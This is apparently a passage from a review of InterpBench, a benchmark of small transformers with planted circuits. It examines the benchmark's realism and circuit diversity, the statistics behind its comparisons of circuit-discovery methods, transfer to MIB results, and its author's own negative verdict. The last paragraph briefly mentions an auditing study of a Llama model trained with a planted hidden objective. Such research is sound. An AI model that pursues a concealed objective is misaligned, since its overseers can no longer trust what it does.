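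Both measures are weak evidence of realism. A histogram doesn't record where the weights are, so shuffling a network's weights at random would destroy what it had learned without changing the histogram. Any network trained by gradient descent from a random start would probably look more natural than one made mostly of zeros. The ACDC curves are likely to show some correlation whatever the mechanism, because nearly every network gets worse as more of it is removed. Even the compiled models reach a correlation of 0.57. The comparison also used networks with the same dimensions as the compiled models, rather than the released networks, which have extra heads.

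In other ways the networks remain unlike language models. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that the program-based models have no normalisation layers, which rescale a component's input in almost every ordinary transformer. The models' gradients are also very small, which affects some discovery methods. The models also lack superposition, which was one of the original complaints about Tracr. Gupta and colleagues did not test feature-finding methods on them because each model performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition. The evidence supports a modest version of their claim, that these are realistic examples of very small networks trained on very simple tasks.

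### How many different circuits are there?

Anders and Garriga-Alonso were the first to report problems with the tasks themselves, writing in a 2024 footnote that some of the early ones did not work as intended and others were "pure memorization". They did not say which, but several tasks require an operation on the letters of a word, such as reversing them. If the network receives each word as a single symbol, it has no access to the letters and can only memorise the answers.

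They considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust. All five have some nodes outside the circuit that matter under zero ablation, unlike the eight models where zeroing the outside nodes has no effect. Some of the cleanest results for SIIT thus come from tasks that are very easy for a network.

Tan and colleagues wanted to train a program on some circuits and test it on others, so they checked the full benchmark to make sure the two sets didn't overlap. They took 84 of the 86 models, leaving out the IOI task. They discarded one because the released network was defective and another 48 because their circuits were identical to those of eight models they kept, which left at most 35 distinct circuits. Some of these are still very similar, and the team's broader similarity tests, which also compare the programs the models implement, place them in no more than 23 groups.

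The circuits repeat because many tasks apply one function to each number separately. Tracr can turn each of these tasks into a single MLP layer, so they differ only in the weights inside that layer. The answer key lists only nodes and edges, so it contains the same circuit for all of them, in which the input feeds the MLP and the MLP feeds the output. Attention heads would add some variety, since SIIT assigns them at random within a layer, but these tasks don't use any.

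Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled every circuit component in 84 of the models for their paper *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They found 163 components, an average of 1.94 per circuit, and 120 of them were MLP layers. The smallest circuits have one component and the largest has ten.

Running a discovery method on 56 networks that share eight circuits shows whether it finds the same circuit reliably, because each network has its own weights. But the runs can't show whether the method works on different kinds of circuit, and a statistical test that treated them as 56 independent problems would make the results look more certain than they are.

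Adding more varied tasks turned out to be difficult. Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 further TracrBench programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which is a more basic failure than a leaky circuit. Only eight succeeded. Some of the 21 might have worked with more tuning, since Gupta and colleagues had to adjust the weight of the strictness loss separately for each of their original tasks. Still, the low success rate suggests that the 59 TracrBench tasks already in the benchmark may be mostly ones that are easy to train with SIIT.

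## What has the benchmark shown about discovery methods, and was it useful?

Gupta and his co-authors used InterpBench to compare five discovery methods on the 16 original program-based models. They scored each method by its AUROC over edges, as in the 2023 evaluation of ACDC.

### The 2024 comparison

- ACDC tests edges one at a time and deletes those whose ablation barely changes the output.
- Node-level Subnetwork Probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps as few nodes as possible while preserving the output.
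- Edge-level SP learns the same kind of mask over edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, without carrying out the ablations.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and the ordinary input.

Node-level SP doesn't score edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found if SP kept the nodes at both ends. This puts the method at a disadvantage, because it can't leave out a false edge between two true nodes. These are the results of comparing each method with ACDC:

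| ACDC against | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node-level SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.56 as small effects and above 0.71 as large.

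ACDC clearly did better than node-level SP and plain EAP. Both effects are large, and both remain statistically significant under the strictest common correction for the ten possible comparisons among five methods (Bonferroni's, which lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005).

The evidence against edge-level SP is much weaker. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is "substantially better" than both versions of SP, but the effect size for the edge-level version is 0.541, below their threshold for a small effect. The p-value of 0.028 is significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which allows a small share of false positives, but not under the stricter Bonferroni correction.

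A p-value this low is odd when there is almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney U-test, which doesn't account for which scores come from the same network. With 16 scores per method and an effect size of 0.541, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The published p-values fit a paired test, which compares two methods network by network. The smallest, 0.000031, equals 2/2¹⁶, the lowest value a paired signed-rank test can produce with 16 networks. A paired test suits this experiment better because some tasks are harder than others. If the researchers did use one, ACDC tended to beat edge-level SP on the same network, but by margins that were small compared with the differences between networks.

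Gupta and colleagues also infer from the p-value of 0.099 that EAP-IG is "as good as ACDC". A non-significant difference on 16 networks can't establish that, and ACDC's measured advantage over EAP-IG was slightly larger than its advantage over edge-level SP. To show that two methods are equally good, they would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference matters and then show that the real difference is smaller. On his website, Gupta makes the opposite mistake when he sums up the ranking as "ACDC works best".

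The comparison supports the case for trained networks over compiled ones. On all but five tasks, ACDC's edge score was at least as high on the compiled version as on the SIIT version, so the planted circuits were usually no easier to find than the compiled ones, and often harder. One clear exception to ACDC's lead was the network that checks whether a word's length is odd or even, where every method except EAP beat it. Gupta and colleagues left the reason to future work.

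### Do the networks favour some methods?

The very small gradients of the SIIT models could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. For an edge from node u to node v, EAP estimates the effect of ablation as

effect ≈ (a_u − a_u′) · ∂m/∂a_v,

where a_u is the output of u on the ordinary input, a_u′ is its output on the corrupted one, and the last term is how strongly the performance measure m responds to a tiny change in the input of v.

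A made-up example shows how EAP can fail. Suppose m equals the value an edge carries up to 1, then stays at 1 for any higher value. The edge carries 2 on the ordinary input and 0 on the corrupted one, so ablating it lowers m from 1 to 0. But m is flat where the edge carries 2, so the gradient there is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 0. EAP-IG averages gradients taken at values between 0 and 2. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct effect, 1.

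Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gradients are small because they trained the networks to 100% on both intervention tests. When a network gives the right answer with high confidence, its loss is nearly flat, so the gradients are small. If they are right, EAP's low scores partly reflect how the benchmark's networks were trained. But AUROC depends only on how the edges are ranked, and shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not change the ranking. To lower the scores, the gradients must have shrunk unevenly, or so far that rounding errors affected the ranking.

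ACDC may also have an advantage because it usually judges edges by interchange interventions, which SIIT also uses in training. Ordinary language models aren't trained this way. EAP and EAP-IG could benefit too, since they estimate the effects of the same interventions. The advantage is partly legitimate, because the planted circuit is only well defined relative to interchange interventions.

### Does failure on a toy network predict failure on a language model?

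Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and perform only one task each, so results may not carry over to larger models. But they argue that failures on the benchmark are informative, because a method that can't find accurate circuits in these networks will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models.

*MIB* allows a partial check of this claim because it tests methods on both its InterpBench-style IOI network and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. On the *Research* page of his website, Gupta describes *MIB* as mainly a combination of complementary benchmarks that various people had made.

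The *MIB* team scored methods by AUROC on the constructed network and by faithfulness on the ordinary models. For the latter, they took circuits C_k containing a share k of the model's edges, from 0.1% to 100%, and calculated the faithfulness f of each, which is 1 when the circuit matches the whole model. The circuit–model distance is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

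A perfect method would score 0, and random circuits score about 0.7. The table gives results for IOI. Methods that ablate edges, or estimate the effect of ablating them, use interchange interventions unless the table notes otherwise.

| Method | InterpBench-style network (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Llama-3.1 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
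| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Exact edge patching ablates each edge in turn and measures the effect, which EAP only estimates. It did worse than random scores on the constructed network but had the best result of any method on GPT-2 small. This contradicts a literal reading of the claim that a method that fails on InterpBench can't give faithful results elsewhere.

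It is not a clean counterexample. GPT-2 small is far from the state of the art, and on Qwen-2.5 exact patching did poorly, as its InterpBench score would suggest. That score, 0.28, is also suspicious, because EAP, which approximates exact patching, scored 0.73. The *MIB* team say they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but the resulting noise should pull a score towards 0.5, not below it. They add that the method considers each edge separately and so may miss joint effects, but EAP has the same limitation. One speculative explanation is that the true edges had large negative effects and the ranking put negative numbers last. In that case, reversing the ranking would turn 0.28 into about 0.72, close to EAP's score.

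Success on the constructed network isn't a reliable guide to success on other models either. Information flow routes, which ablates nothing and scores an edge by how similar one node's output is to the next node's input, matched one version of EAP-IG on the constructed network but did worse than random scores on Llama-3.1. Across the ten methods that the team ran on all three of the smaller networks, the rank correlation with performance on the constructed network is about 0 for GPT-2 small and about 0.65 for Qwen-2.5. Ten methods and one constructed network are too few to settle whether results transfer. Random scores also got 0.44 on the constructed network, where 0.5 would be expected, so small differences between methods there mean little.

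The same table gives some evidence on whether SIIT networks favour methods that use interchange interventions. On the constructed network, EAP did slightly better with mean ablation (0.78) than with interchange interventions (0.73). On the ordinary models, interchange interventions did better, but the team also used them to measure faithfulness on those models.

These comparisons treat faithfulness on ordinary models as the result to predict, but faithfulness is not ground truth. Tan and colleagues show the problem on constructed networks, where they could measure both faithfulness and agreement with the known circuit. Edge-level SP and EAP ranked the true edges about equally well, with an average precision (a score that gives most weight to the top of the ranking) of 0.509 and 0.487. But SP's circuits were much more faithful, with a distance of 0.047 against 0.168 for EAP. A researcher with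 only the faithfulness scores would have wrongly concluded that SP was much better at finding the known circuit.

The best reason to keep a constructed network in a benchmark of language models is that its known circuit makes it possible to check completeness, that is, whether a method found every part that matters. *MIB* includes one for this reason and describes completeness as infeasible to compute on ordinary models. Constructed networks can also distinguish between methods that score almost the same on faithfulness. Four of the methods in the table had distances of 0.02 or 0.03 on GPT-2 small, but their AUROCs on the constructed network ranged from 0.28 to 0.81.

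Developers of new methods have not always reported InterpBench scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on *MIB* in which three teams entered eight circuit-discovery methods. The organisers ranked them by faithfulness on ordinary models. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another filtered out edges that EAP-IG scored as positive on some samples and negative on others. Both approaches did well, but the results table gives InterpBench scores only for the older baselines, not for the teams' methods. It is therefore unknown whether the new methods find true circuits more accurately or only find more faithful ones.

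### Known circuits as training data

Tan and colleagues used InterpBench to train a program to recognise circuits, which its creators had not done. Other discovery methods start afresh on each network, but this one, Graph Circuit Learning, needs to train on many networks with correctly labelled edges. Such labels aren't available for ordinary models.

The program describes each edge by six vectors, including what the edge carries on an ordinary and on a corrupted input, and the gradient at its receiving end. A graph neural network then combines this description with those of neighbouring edges and estimates how likely the edge is to belong to the circuit. Tan and colleagues trained it on 25 networks and tested it on 16 others, 15 of them from InterpBench. Its median AUROC was 0.946, and 0.926 when they stopped it from passing information between edges.

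These figures come from circuits of ten fixed sizes. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues also scored each method over all its thresholds, and reran the five methods from the 2024 comparison on the same 16 networks:

| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.960 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.945 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.855 |
| Node-level SP | 0.848 |

The learned program was competitive but did not beat the best existing methods. In the reruns, ACDC and EAP-IG still rank highest, but plain EAP, which had clearly lost to both versions of SP in 2024, now beats both. Tan and colleagues used a different selection of networks, and they used separate validation networks to choose whether to rank edges by raw or absolute scores. Either difference could explain the change, but EAP's poor performance in 2024 was not an inevitable result of small gradients in SIIT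 networks.

AUROCs this high make the methods look more accurate than they are. In the median test network, only 5.7% of the edges belong to the circuit, so a method can rank most false edges low and still rank many others above true ones. When Tan and colleagues limited each proposed circuit to the size of the true one, ACDC had a median precision of 0.708 and a median recall of 0.562, meaning that about 70% of the edges it returned were correct and it missed more than 40% of the true ones. For the learned program, the figures were 0.534 and 0.462. This is one of the benchmark's more useful findings about discovery methods, and nobody could have measured it without knowing the true circuits.

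It isn't yet known whether a program trained this way would work on a language model. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to constructed networks and leave tests on real models to future work. Their largest test network has 1,520 edges, about a twentieth as many as GPT-2 small. The program could also learn peculiarities of SIIT training. For instance, SIIT greatly shrinks the outputs of some nodes outside the circuit, so a program could score well on these networks by treating nodes with small outputs as unimportant, which might fail on an ordinary model.

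### Gupta's own verdict

In an undated retrospective on his website, Gupta asks whether InterpBench was useful and answers, "Not really. Things don't scale." He still finds the work elegant, but calls it "completely useless".

One reason he gives is that the method took far too long to get working, even on Tracr programs. Later experience supports him. The *MIB* team needed 70 hours on an H100, a powerful data-centre graphics card, to train their final IOI network, which is no larger than the one in InterpBench. Tan and colleagues tried to plant more programs, but most did not produce a working network.

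He also argues that researchers would have to add realistic features, such as superposition between nodes, by hand, and that the number of interventions would grow exponentially "if done naively". With 20 nodes outside the circuit, there are already more than a million combinations to ablate. Picking combinations at random, as the revised SIIT does, keeps the amount of computation manageable, but training a large network this way would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

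His remaining reasons concern the field more than the benchmark. He considers circuit discovery based on activations "doomed", without giving a detailed argument, and points out that researchers now have to deal with reasoning models and large groups of agents. A circuit like the one for IOI explains how a model chooses a single word. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, so even a perfect explanation of one word would leave most of its behaviour unexplained. If Gupta is right, a better benchmark would not help, because the methods it tests would not matter much.

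"Completely useless" is still too harsh. Tan and colleagues could not have trained their program without labelled circuits, Geng and colleagues used the networks to show how badly zero ablation can mislead a comparison between circuits, and Khan and colleagues used them to test whether AI agents can explain circuit components. But all of these are studies of interpretability methods. InterpBench was motivated by the problem of establishing that a circuit found in a large language model is correct, and none of these studies used it for that, so later work supports Gupta's verdict on that point.

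Gupta has since worked on another kind of test with a known answer, on a much larger model. According to his *Research* page, in December 2025 he used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to replicate a model with a planted hidden objective. The known answer in that test is the model's objective, whereas in InterpBench it is the circuit.
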